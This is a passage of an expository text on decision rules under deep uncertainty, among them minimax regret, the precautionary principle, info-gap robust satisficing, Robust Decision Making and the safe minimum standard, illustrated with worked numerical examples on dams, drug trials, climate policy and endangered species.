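The economist Charles Manski has been the main advocate of minimax regret for public policy. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he criticizes how researchers advise governments. When several theories fit the evidence equally well, researchers often pick one because it is simple or conventional, and then make exact predictions from it. Manski would have them report every result that the data and some well-supported assumptions allow. The planner then needs a decision rule that works with a range of results.

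Manski doesn't object to a decision-maker putting a probability distribution over the range of possibilities if she finds one credible. If she finds none credible, he prefers minimax regret to maximin because it measures how much her ignorance could worsen her result compared with the best she could have achieved.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows how maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. A planner knows how well off people are under the present policy, and learns from a vote who would prefer a new one, but not by how much. Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90 per cent vote for the new policy. Average welfare under it could be as high as 0.96, or as low as 0.54 if its supporters gain almost nothing and its opponents lose everything. Under maximin, the planner keeps the present policy,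 as she would after any vote short of unanimity. Under minimax regret, she changes it, because the greatest possible regret is 0.36 from keeping it and only 0.06 from changing it. In this case, she would change it whenever more than 60 per cent voted in favour.

Manski also uses regret to criticise hypothesis tests in medicine. Researchers conventionally design trials to allow a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing one that is better. The theory of testing does not explain why patients should prefer these figures, or take into account how much each error would harm them. In a trial, the regret of a rule is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss.

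Suppose a new drug would save either ten more or ten fewer lives per hundred patients than the existing one. A test with a 5 per cent chance of adopting the new drug when it is worse, and a 20 per cent chance of rejecting it when it is better, has a greatest regret of 2 lives per hundred. A rule that balanced the two errors, using the same normally distributed data, would have about an 11 per cent chance of each and a greatest regret of about 1.1.

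A planner who can give different people different treatments may be able to reduce her regret further. Suppose treatment A has an average benefit between 0.4 and 0.6, and B one between 0.2 and 0.9. Maximin gives everyone A. The greatest regret is 0.5 if everyone gets A and 0.4 if everyone gets B. By Manski's formula, the planner should give B to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.4}\approx 56\%$$

of patients and A to the rest, which cuts the greatest regret to about 0.22. The cost is that identical patients receive different treatments, one of which is probably worse. And a single dam can't be split in this way.

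The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) says that minimax has been the most widely used approach in theoretical work on policy choice since Manski's 2004 paper. It interprets the greatest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for not getting the best policy. But the minimax-regret rule is often hard to compute. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that researchers know the exact rule in very few cases, and offers a way to approximate it for treatments that either succeed or fail.

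Manski says that a planner who can't narrow the possible theories down to one can call her choice reasonable, but not optimal. He is right, since maximin, expected welfare and minimax regret all have defensible uses. The argument for minimax regret is strongest when a planner fears missed benefits as much as harm.

### The precautionary principle

In public debate, worst-case reasoning usually appears as the precautionary principle. The version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is consistent with expected-utility theory, which never requires certainty before acting. Stronger versions forbid an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. Taleb and his co-authors defended a version of this kind for risks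 of global ruin.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle makes sense as maximin, restricted by conditions from John Rawls. Under these conditions, maximin applies only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it would secure, and could not accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added that the outcomes they consider must be realistic, and thought that climate change might meet the conditions. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet them, since he knows that flying is safe and cares a lot about the better job.

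These conditions keep maximin from giving absurd results, but they also bring it close to expected utility. Suppose a safe policy is worth 10, and a risky one is worth 11 if all goes well and −1,000 if it doesn't. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the risky policy only if the chance of disaster were below about one in 1,000, and someone with no reliable probabilities could hardly be confident that it was. The two rules therefore recommend the same policy across almost the whole credal set, and Gardiner's principle is useful mainly because the planner doesn't have to argue about which probability to use.

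The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered two narrower principles in the same year. His principle for irreversible harm tells regulators to pay something to keep their options open while they learn more. This is the quasi-option value again, so a government that plans sequentially already follows the principle. His principle for catastrophic harm tells regulators to take the full expected cost of unlikely disasters seriously and to spend extra as insurance. The principles depart from expected utility only in allowing regulators to try to eliminate the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, provided that doing so doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers.

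Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which is that they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is proven safe may let patients die whom the drug would have saved.

One reply is that maximin ranks options, so it can't rule out all of them. If the worst result of nuclear power is bad but the worst result of coal is worse, a planner using maximin chooses nuclear power. This works as long as the planner can tell which worst case is worse, but if both options might end in the same catastrophe, maximin gives no reason to choose one over the other.

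The philosopher Daniel Steel gave another reply in 2015. He requires a regulator to judge the precaution by the same standard as the activity it is meant to prevent. If a merely conceivable chance of disaster is enough to rule out coal, but would also rule out nuclear power, the regulator must ask for stronger evidence until the standard rules out only one of them. This makes the principle consistent. But perhaps no level of evidence separates the two, and then the regulator needs some way to compare their dangers, which is what the principle was supposed to avoid.

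### States that are only partly possible

All these rules depend on which states the planner counts as possible. If she adds a far-fetched disaster, maximin may forbid an activity it would otherwise have allowed. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is sensible, but Dominitz and Manski admit that words such as "realistic" and "credible" only move the vagueness elsewhere.

They suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a degree of membership, $\mu(s)$, a number between 0 and 1 that says how far a state belongs on the list. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the planner can raise one without lowering another. Minimax regret then becomes

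$$\min_{a}\ \max_{s}\ \mu(s)\Big[\max_{d}w(d,s)-w(a,s)\Big]$$

where $w$ is welfare.

Suppose a clinician must choose between monitoring a patient and treating her aggressively. Monitoring is worth 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, while treatment is worth 0.7 either way. The clinician should treat if the chance of illness is above 30 per cent. One study puts it at 10 per cent and another at 40. If the first is right, treating has a regret of 0.2, and if the second is right, monitoring has a regret of 0.1, so ordinary minimax regret recommends monitoring. It would still recommend monitoring if twenty more studies put the chance at 35 per cent, because the rule depends only on the extreme estimates.

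If the clinician gives the 10 per cent figure a degree of 0.4 and the 40 per cent figure a degree of 1, the weighted regrets are 0.08 for treating and 0.1 for monitoring, so she should treat. Twenty studies near 35 per cent can now affect the decision because they give her a reason to lower the degree of the outlying 10 per cent figure, but she has to make that judgement herself.

Dominitz and Manski weight the other rules in the same way. Weighted expected welfare usually amounts to ordinary expected utility, since dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. Here the probabilities would be 2/7 and 5/7. Weighted maximin can switch away from an option when the state in which that option is better gets a higher degree. Suppose option A pays 5 in a dry year and 3 in a wet one, while B pays 4 and 6. If dry years have a degree of 0.5 and wet years a degree of 1, the lowest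 weighted payoffs are 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks A. If we raise the degree of dry years to 1, the lowest weighted payoffs become 3 for A and 4 for B, so the rule picks B.

This reversal can't happen when every payoff is negative, although Dominitz and Manski's own example assumes negative payoffs. This dependence on sign makes the fault look more serious, since the zero point of a utility scale is usually arbitrary. Regret doesn't have this problem because it has a natural zero, the best option in each state.

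The method also allows for a residual state, which covers every possibility the planner hasn't listed. Economists who modelled the Federal Reserve's thinking since 1960 assumed it chose among three theories of inflation, two of which nobody had yet developed when the period began. They gave each of those two a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski say that these theories belonged in the residual state at the time.

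Regret-based rules require only limits on how much better one policy could be than another in the residual state, not a probability distribution over welfare there. Suppose gradual cuts in carbon emissions beat rapid ones by 2 in weighted welfare across the known climate models, and their greatest weighted regret is 3, compared with 4 for rapid cuts. The planner gives the residual state a degree of 0.1 and thinks rapid cuts would be better there by anything from 0 to 50. Weighted welfare then gives no ranking, because the residual state could add anything from 0 to 5 in favour of rapid cuts. Under minimax regret, the planner should cut rapidly, because the greatest weighted regret from gradual cuts rises to 5 while that from rapid cuts stays at 4.

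Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle as a belief that surprises will favour the safer policy. This interpretation avoids paralysis, because a planner who also feared surprises from rapid cuts could add the regret from those surprises to the comparison. But minimax regret recommends rapid cuts here only if their advantage in the residual state could exceed 40, and the planner has to decide how large that advantage could be for events that no existing model describes.

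## Robust satisficing across many possible futures

Under maximin and minimax regret, a single extreme state can determine the choice. A planner can instead decide what result would be good enough and look for an option that achieves it across a wide range of states or probability distributions. This is robust satisficing, and many engineers and policy analysts who work on deep uncertainty recommend it. The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for a different problem.

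### Satisficing as a way to search

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that the standard theory demands calculations that nobody can perform in a complicated situation. Sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100.

Another of his examples is a woman selling a house, who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. She sets an aspiration level, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. She raises the level if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. To find the best acceptance price for each day, she would have to work backwards from the last day and know the probability distribution of offers on every later day.

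Suppose she has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and she must take the last one if she rejects the first two. The best plan is to hold out for $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second, which yields $16,953 on average. A fixed minimum of $15,000 on both days yields $16,875, and even poorly chosen minimums of $12,000 and $18,000 yield about $16,000 and $16,400. Her shortcut therefore costs very little in expected value.

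In 1984, the philosopher Michael Slote defended a different kind of satisficing, in which someone may rationally sell for a good enough price even if she knows she could get more with no extra effort. Simon's reasons don't support this, because a seller with both offers in front of her has nothing left to search for or calculate. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust satisficing is also a way of choosing among options that are already available, so its defenders can't justify it by the effort of searching either.

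### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed Robust Decision Making at the research organisation RAND around the year 2000. Thorstad illustrates the method in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* with the Thames Estuary 2100 Project, which had to decide how high a flood wall would need to be to protect London until 2100. Climate models could not reliably predict local water levels that far ahead.

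The analysts first build a computer model that links water levels, wall heights and urban development to floods and costs. They run the model for each policy, here a wall of a particular height, in a large number of futures. Then they use algorithms to find the conditions under which each policy fails. A low wall might fail only if the water rises quickly and people also build a lot of houses near the river. The analysts can use these findings to design new policies, add futures that show how the policies differ, and run the model again.

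People seem to take naturally to the last step. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and they couldn't work out the odds. Many wouldn't keep to the given options and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event.

Lempert and his colleagues call a strategy robust if choosing it leads to little regret across a wide range of plausible futures. They accept that analysts should maximise expected utility when the risks are well defined.

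### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-emission energy. In their model, producers choose between technologies, learn from each other's experience, and may make a technology cheaper by adopting it. The model has more than 40 parameters, and nobody had good estimates for many of them.

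Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to find combinations of parameter values that were consistent with what was known. The model had to reproduce the energy markets and emissions of 1995, and no technology could spread from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years. The search found 1,611 such combinations.

They compared the regret of three strategies, measured in discounted economic output between 1995 and 2045. The first was a tax that began at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 per cent a year, but fell back to its starting level if the world economy began to shrink. The second was a subsidy for low-emission technologies that began at 40 per cent of their cost. It ended when these technologies had won half the market, or after 15 years if they hadn't won a fifth of it. The third combined the two.

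Running every strategy in every future would have taken too long, so Robalino and Lempert varied five important parameters and held the rest at their averages. The tax alone did best when producers had similar preferences and learned little from each other, and when using a technology did little to lower its cost. Otherwise the combined strategy did best, because the subsidy went to the producers who were most eager to switch, and their experience helped everyone else. The subsidy alone was never a viable response to climate change. Robalino and Lempert concluded that policymakers should prefer the combined strategy if they think the odds are about 1 to 2 that these social benefits are important.

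They then searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for counterexamples. The tax alone did better in some further cases, in which producers learned little or nothing, or energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, results varied too much by chance between runs to show which strategy did better.

This search for failures is the most convincing part of the study, but it used only one model. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert made climate damage depend on current emissions instead of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, and the results were less favourable to the combined strategy. A strategy can do well for every parameter value the analysts try and still depend on an equation they never changed, and more runs can't reveal a possibility left out of the model.

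### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from one estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option stopped being good enough. Let $R(q,u)$ be the payoff of option $q$ if the unknown quantity is $u$, let $U(h)$ be the set of values within a distance $h$ of the estimate, and let $r$ be the payoff the planner requires. The robustness of the option is

$$\hat h(q,r)=\max\Big\{h:\ \min_{u\in U(h)}R(q,u)\ \ge\ r\Big\}$$

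which is the largest error in the estimate at which the option is still sure to deliver $r$. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, contrasts two decision-makers. An optimiser picks the option with the highest payoff if the estimate is right, while a robust satisficer picks the one with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the government in the dam example estimates the chance $p$ of a suitable river at 50 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expected value is $4p-1 = 1$ for building and $1.5p = 0.75$ for waiting, so an optimiser builds. A robust satisficer's choice depends on the expected payoff she requires.

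| Required payoff | Largest tolerable error if it builds | Largest tolerable error if it waits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.5 points | 30 points | Wait |
| 0.6 | 10 points | 10 points | Either |
| 0.7 | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | Build |

Waiting loses value more slowly than building as the river's prospects worsen, so a government with modest requirements waits. A government that needs a value of 0.7 builds, because waiting would barely reach that even if the estimate were right.

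#### Is it a local version of maximin?

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich argues in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that this measure is a simple case of Wald's maximin. Suppose that, for any error $h$, an option scores $h$ if it meets the requirement and minus infinity if it doesn't. Choosing the $h$ with the best worst-case score over $U(h)$ then gives exactly the robustness formula.

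Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires a planner to say how wrong the estimate could be, while info-gap theory requires her to say what payoff she needs, and that the two rules can lead to different choices. If the government thinks its estimate could be wrong by up to 20 points, the lowest expected values are 0.45 for waiting and 0.2 for building, so under maximin it waits. Under info-gap theory with a requirement of 0.7, it builds. Both are right, since Sniedovich is describing info-gap's mathematical form and Ben-Haim is describing what the planner has to supply.

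Sniedovich's other, more damaging objection is that the measure is local, because it shows only how large the safe region around the estimate is. Suppose a farmer's best estimate of next year's rainfall is 500 millimetres, but it could be anything up to 1,000. Crop A yields enough with any rainfall from 480 to 1,000 millimetres, and crop B only from 470 to 530. Crop A can tolerate an error of 20 millimetres and crop B an error of 30, so B ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though A is the better choice if the farmer has little confidence in the estimate.

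Ben-Haim (2015) responds to both objections in a list of frequently asked questions. He argues that the method is not local because $h$ has no upper limit, so the sets $U(h)$ eventually include every possible value. The sets do, but the calculation stops at the first failure, so it never counts crop A's good yields in wet years.

The objection does not apply to the dam example, because each option meets the requirement whenever $p$ is above some cut-off, and the more robust option has the lower cut-off. The more robust option is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever distribution $p$ has. A planner can check whether localness matters by looking at where each option fails. The dispute has still continued, and Sniedovich (2022) dates it to a report he posted in 2006.

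### Why not use a best guess?

The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to do their best with the probabilities and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad read the main argument for robustness as an objection to this advice. A policy that is best under one guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other distributions that the evidence allows. A government that guesses 45 per cent builds the dam, but if the true chance is 30 per cent, which the records also allow, waiting is worth more than twice as much as building.

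Broome could answer that a careful guess already gives some weight to the lower figures. The objection is strongest when there is no reason to prefer 45 per cent to, say, 35 per cent, a figure at which the government should wait.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar objection to maxmin expected utility and to the version of Hurwicz's rule that uses a credal set. Suppose one tax policy has expected payoffs of 10, 9 and 2 under three distributions, and another has 10, 3 and 2.1. Maxmin expected utility selects the second, as does Hurwicz's rule if it gives the worst case any weight, because both rules ignore the middle figure. The complaint that seems natural here, that one or two distributions determine the choice regardless of all the others, assumes that we can say which policy does better under most of the distributions.

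### The hidden probability

Lempert has named Martin Starr's 1966 domain criterion as an inspiration for robust satisficing. Under Starr's criterion, the decision-maker considers every possible probability distribution and chooses the option with the highest expected utility under the largest share of them, but that share is hard to measure.

Suppose the records put the chance of a suitable river between 20 and 55 per cent, and the government chooses whichever option is better over more of that range. Building is better than waiting when the chance is above 40 per cent. Those values make up 43 per cent of the range, so the government waits. If it measures the same range in odds, from 1 to 4 up to 11 to 9, building is better over 57 per cent of it, so the government builds. The records give no reason to prefer either scale.

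Starr treated all the distributions as equally likely. But if every chance between 20 and 55 per cent is equally likely, the government's overall probability of a suitable river is the average, 37.5 per cent. The government then has the single probability it was supposed to lack, and it can maximise expected utility. Savage made this point against probabilities of probabilities in general.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible solution. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, think the right response to vague evidence is a vague state of belief, which the whole credal set represents. On this view no member of the set is the correct one, so a measure of how much of the set favours an option is not a probability that anything is true. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making often write as if there were a correct distribution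 that nobody knows.

The reply also fails for an analyst who counts futures, because only one of them will happen. If she counts them equally and picks the option that is satisfactory in the most futures, she is maximising expected utility with equal probabilities and a utility of 1 for a satisfactory result and 0 for any other. A count over Robalino and Lempert's 1,611 combinations would also depend on where their algorithm happened to search. They avoided such a count by asking what probabilities would favour each strategy, but they still divided economies into six classes, varied the probability of the class with the weakest social benefits, and split the remaining probability equally among the other five.

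### Good enough or best?

Starr's domain criterion selects the option that is best under the most distributions, so a concern for robustness doesn't by itself require satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing the distributions in a credal set to voters. Under the domain criterion, each distribution votes for the option that is best under it, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each votes for every option that is acceptable under it, as in approval voting.

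Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The mix wins, but if somebody splits the mix into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide equally, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 per cent for each version. With approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the tax would not win just because the ballot had changed. This matters for policy choices because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

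Satisficing protects against irrelevant options only if the threshold is fixed. If "good enough" means "low regret", as it usually does in Robust Decision Making, a new option can change the result. In the dam example, if a regret of 1 or less is acceptable, building passes in both states. Once the company offers its fishery lease, building passes only on a suitable river, although the dam itself is no worse. Lempert and his colleagues prefer regret because it helps decision-makers choose strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against irrelevant options is more important. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable, in which case no policy would have any regret.

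Their argument shows that approval voting is better than one rival, but not that it is better than methods in which voters rank all the options without needing a threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad call this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. Approval voting also ignores how much voters gain or lose, so an option that barely passes the threshold counts the same as an excellent one.

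### The dam with a threshold of no loss

Suppose the government regards any result without a loss as satisfactory. With the discount factor still at 0.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Suitable river | Unsuitable river | States without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting and never building both pass in every state, so the rule ranks them equally, even though waiting is at least as good in both states and better in one. Mogensen and Thorstad would avoid this result by making robust satisfactoriness necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. The government could then rule out never building because waiting dominates it.

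That repair is reasonable but insufficient. If the anglers pay 0.1 for a promise never to build, waiting no longer dominates never building. Both options still pass, so the government has no reason to prefer waiting, even though waiting could bring 1.5.

The verdict also depends on what has to be satisfactory. Simon (1953), in an early draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed several possible tests. An option could pass if all its outcomes reach the threshold, if its expected value does, or if the chance of falling short is small enough. Building fails the first test because it can lose 1. If the chance of a suitable river is between 30 and 70 per cent, building has an expected value of at least 0.2, so it passes the second test throughout that range. If the government accepts up to an even chance of a loss, building passes the third test only when the chance of a suitable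 river is at least 50 per cent.

### Who sets the threshold, and does the method help?

A higher threshold can reverse the choice. If the government wants a payoff of at least 1, building and waiting each pass in one state. If it wants at least 2, only building can pass, so the government takes the option that can lose money. The official who sets the threshold may therefore settle the decision before the analysis begins. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from Lempert and his colleagues on how small a "small regret" has to be, and presume that decision-makers set their own limit. Analysts could publish results for a range of thresholds to show where the ranking changes.

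Simon's house seller adjusts her aspiration level as offers come in, but a government building one permanent dam gets no such feedback. Circumstances sometimes set the threshold, as when a firm has to earn enough to repay a loan. Expected-utility theory can handle these cases with a utility function that drops sharply at the threshold. But the planner still needs probabilities, and robust satisficing is meant for people who don't have them.

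Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when nobody can specify meaningful probabilities. Thorstad sees Robust Decision Making more modestly, as a heuristic for institutions. It leaves out some relevant information to highlight the rest, and it emphasizes finding options and revising models. Institutions, unlike most individuals, have the time and computing power it requires, and they often have to deliberate as a group and explain their decisions to the public. Analysts have used it to plan Israel's energy supply, city water systems and London's flood defences.

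A heuristic needs a record of success, and Lempert and his colleagues agree that only empirical tests can show whether their method improves decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the existing studies examine how decision-makers use and perceive the tools, because the long-run results of the decisions aren't known yet. Plenty of evidence shows that traditional forecasting does badly under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour Robust Decision Making over other alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem right. A more practical argument for the procedure is that searching for the conditions under which a plan fails can expose a weakness before anything is built, whichever rule the planners then use to choose.

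## Rules that keep options open

A planner who can't find one plan that is good enough in every future can still choose a first step that leaves her several ways to continue. She may value this flexibility because she expects to use it, a benefit already included in sequential planning. Or she may follow a rule of keeping options open without working out what they are worth.

### Preference for flexibility

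In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied someone who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. If she knew what she would want, she would value a menu only for its best item. Kreps allowed her to prefer a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone.

He assumed that she can rank all the menus drawn from a finite list of items, and added two conditions. The first is that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The second is that if adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better after the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that a person meets both conditions if and only if she ranks menus as though by

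$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s)$$

where each $s$ is a taste she might have later and $U(x,s)$ is the weighted value of item $x$ under that taste. Suppose a diner is booking a table for next week and might by then want fish or steak.

| Menu | Best item if she wants fish | Best item if she wants steak | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Steak only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fish and steak | 6 | 4 | 10 |

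Adding steak to the fish menu is worth 3, because she would switch to it in one of the two cases. The second condition excludes a diner who thinks a menu offers no real choice until it has three dishes, because she would value adding steak to a menu of fish and salad but not to a menu of fish alone.

The formula resembles expected utility, but it doesn't determine her probabilities. The 6 for fish could represent a 50 per cent chance of a dish worth 12 or a 75 per cent chance of one worth 8. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people rank a richer set of menus and showed that their choices then determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, noted that such models still can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters, so his own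 model lets a person's choice of menu depend on information.

We also can't infer from the theorem why someone likes large menus. A person who ranks menus only by their number of items also meets both conditions. Kreps's formula fits her if there is one possible taste for each item, under which that item is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. She may never have thought about her future tastes, but she chooses as if every item had the same weighted chance of being the only one she will want. Nehring (1999) instead interprets a preference for flexibility as reflecting contingencies that a person expects to arise but can't foresee.

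Kreps's first condition also applies less often than it seems, because it requires one menu to contain the other. A government that postpones the dam can still choose later between a dam and a free river, but it gives up having a dam this year. With a discount factor of 0.1, waiting is worth 0.15 and building now is worth 1, so the government should build now even though waiting leaves it more options.

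### The safe minimum standard

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard, a rule for resources that people can lose forever. For a species, meeting the standard means keeping it out of the critical zone, where so few animals or so little habitat remain that its survival is in doubt. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) formulated the rule as saying that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large.

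Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied it to the California condor, a vulture of which only about 50 remained. Its last major nesting area was thought promising for oil and gas, but drilling there would almost certainly have killed off the species. Bishop estimated the lost benefits of development at about $3 million a year, or perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. This was probably an overestimate, because he assumed that the price of oil would stay constant. He didn't try to value the condor because, he argued, nobody could foresee what use it might have, just as nobody could have predicted that a fungus would yield penicillin.

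Ciriacy-Wantrup had justified the standard by minimax, which is maximin applied to losses. Bishop saw that this was too strict. If extinction could cost at most $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 under the rule to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. The rule also requires a list of possible losses, and no such list exists for extinction. He instead compared the standard to fire insurance, which a homeowner buys if the premium is small and may refuse if it isn't.

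Minimax doesn't always favour preservation, even with a list of losses. Ready and Bishop showed in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (1991) that two equally plausible games lead to opposite choices. For illustration, suppose preserving a plant means a loss of 3, and an epidemic would mean a loss of 100 unless the plant provided a cure. If the plant is known to contain the cure but the epidemic may never come, the greatest loss is 3 with preservation and 100 without it, so minimax favours preservation. If the epidemic is certain but the plant may be useless, the greatest loss is 103 with preservation and 100 without it, so minimax favours letting the plant die out.

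Ready and Bishop concluded that game theory can't justify the standard. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, replied that it can. Minimax regret would justify the standard in this example, because in both games the greatest regret is 3 from preserving the plant and 97 from losing it.

Expected-value reasoning often supports the standard too. Paying $3 million a year to save the condor is worthwhile if there is at least a one in 1,000 chance that its loss would cost $3 billion a year. Bishop argued that the lower the cost of preservation, the more likely the benefits are to exceed it. The standard is therefore a sensible shortcut when preservation is cheap. When it is expensive, someone has to decide which costs are unacceptable, and Bishop saw this as a question of how to share burdens between generations.

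*The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, a later paper by Bishop and Scott, calls the standard a soft constraint. Economists first assume that society will preserve the species, then work out the cheapest way to do it. This tells the public how much it would cost to avoid passing the risk to its descendants. The public may still decide that the cost is too high.

Critics doubt that the losses from extinction are large, arguing that with so many species, another can usually do the same job. One study that Bishop and Scott discuss estimated that an additional species was worth about $33,000 to drug research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of projected world output. Bishop and Scott answer that the estimate covers only drugs and assumes that close substitutes are available. The researchers behind the estimate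 later found that the value of a species depended heavily on the choice of model.

The estimate also discounts future losses at 3 per cent a year, so a dollar lost a century from now counts for about five cents today. Bishop and Scott compare the present generation to a trustee, who under American law must be more careful with other people's property than with her own. This is a good reason to be more risk-averse on behalf of later generations, but a planner can include that extra risk aversion in her utility function. Bishop and Scott's stronger reason for a separate rule is that nobody knows all the possible results of an extinction, let alone their probabilities.

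### Counting the plans that remain

The safe minimum standard protects one resource. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, considered companies that spread a series of investments over many years, during which the plan that looked best at the start may turn out badly. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta developed a way to compare first steps by the flexibility they leave. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of an initial commitment $i$ as

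$$r_i=\frac{n(S_i)}{n(S)}$$

Here $n(S)$ is the number of acceptable options at the end of the planning period, and $n(S_i)$ is how many of them the planner can still reach after making the commitment.

Suppose a health council has to buy one of two sites, and its analysts find eight acceptable ways to organise the region's hospitals in 20 years' time. Six are possible from the northern site and four from the southern one, including two that are possible from either. The northern site allows 75% of the plans and the southern site 50%, so a council that wants the larger share should buy the northern site. But suppose each of the two plans that need the southern site comes in four versions that differ only in the order the wards open. If the analysts count the versions separately, there are 14 plans, of which six are possible from the north and ten from the south. The shares are now 43% and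 71%, so the council should buy the southern site.

The analysts could prevent this by giving each plan a weight and dividing that weight among the plan's versions. If the weight is the chance that a plan will turn out to be the best, the ratio becomes the probability that the best plan will still be available. Losing some plans would matter more than losing others, so the weights should also reflect how much better each plan is than its substitutes. With those weights, the council is calculating expected utility. A plain count doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because it gives every plan the same weight.

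A planner can choose between two sites without weights if one allows every plan that the other does and the sites are otherwise equally good. This is Kreps's first condition, and it doesn't require probabilities. It doesn't help with the two hospital sites, because each allows plans that the other rules out.

The ratio also doesn't account for how much delay reduces the payoffs of the plans it counts. If both a dam and a free river are acceptable in the end, waiting has a robustness of 1 and building has a robustness of 1/2, whatever the discount factor. When the discount factor is 0.1, a delayed dam on a suitable river would yield only 0.3 instead of 3. An analyst could correct the ratio by no longer counting the delayed dam as acceptable, but would have to compare the payoffs first.

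These problems are less serious if the ratio is one part of a discussion. Best, Parston and Rosenhead (*Robustness in Practice*, 1986) used robustness analysis to design a planning system for a regional health council in Ontario. They surveyed experts with the Delphi method, which normally brings a group towards agreement, but sorted the answers to obtain futures that differed in important ways. They then compared sets of first actions by the useful flexibility each preserved. Wong and Rosenhead (*A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*, 2000) revised the scores, partly in response to empirical research.

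### Adaptive policy pathways

Planners also need a way to decide when to change course, which a count of the remaining plans doesn't provide. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods for this purpose. One arranges possible actions in sequences, and the other identifies signposts, the developments that planners should monitor to see whether the plan needs to change. The paper uses the combined approach to draw up a long-term water plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, and concludes that the approach deserves further testing.

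Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe the main steps of this planning method. Planners identify the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its objectives, which they call its adaptation tipping point. They draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, showing different routes to the same objectives and the points where they can switch between routes. The resulting strategy lists what to do now, what to keep available for later, and which signals should prompt the next step.

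Suppose a city can cheaply raise its sea wall enough to protect itself until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. After that it will need a flood barrier, which takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the city must start building the barrier when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If the sea rises by 2 centimetres a year, the city must start at 10 centimetres. A city that always starts at 10 centimetres will be safe in both cases, but in the slower case it will finish the barrier 20 years early.

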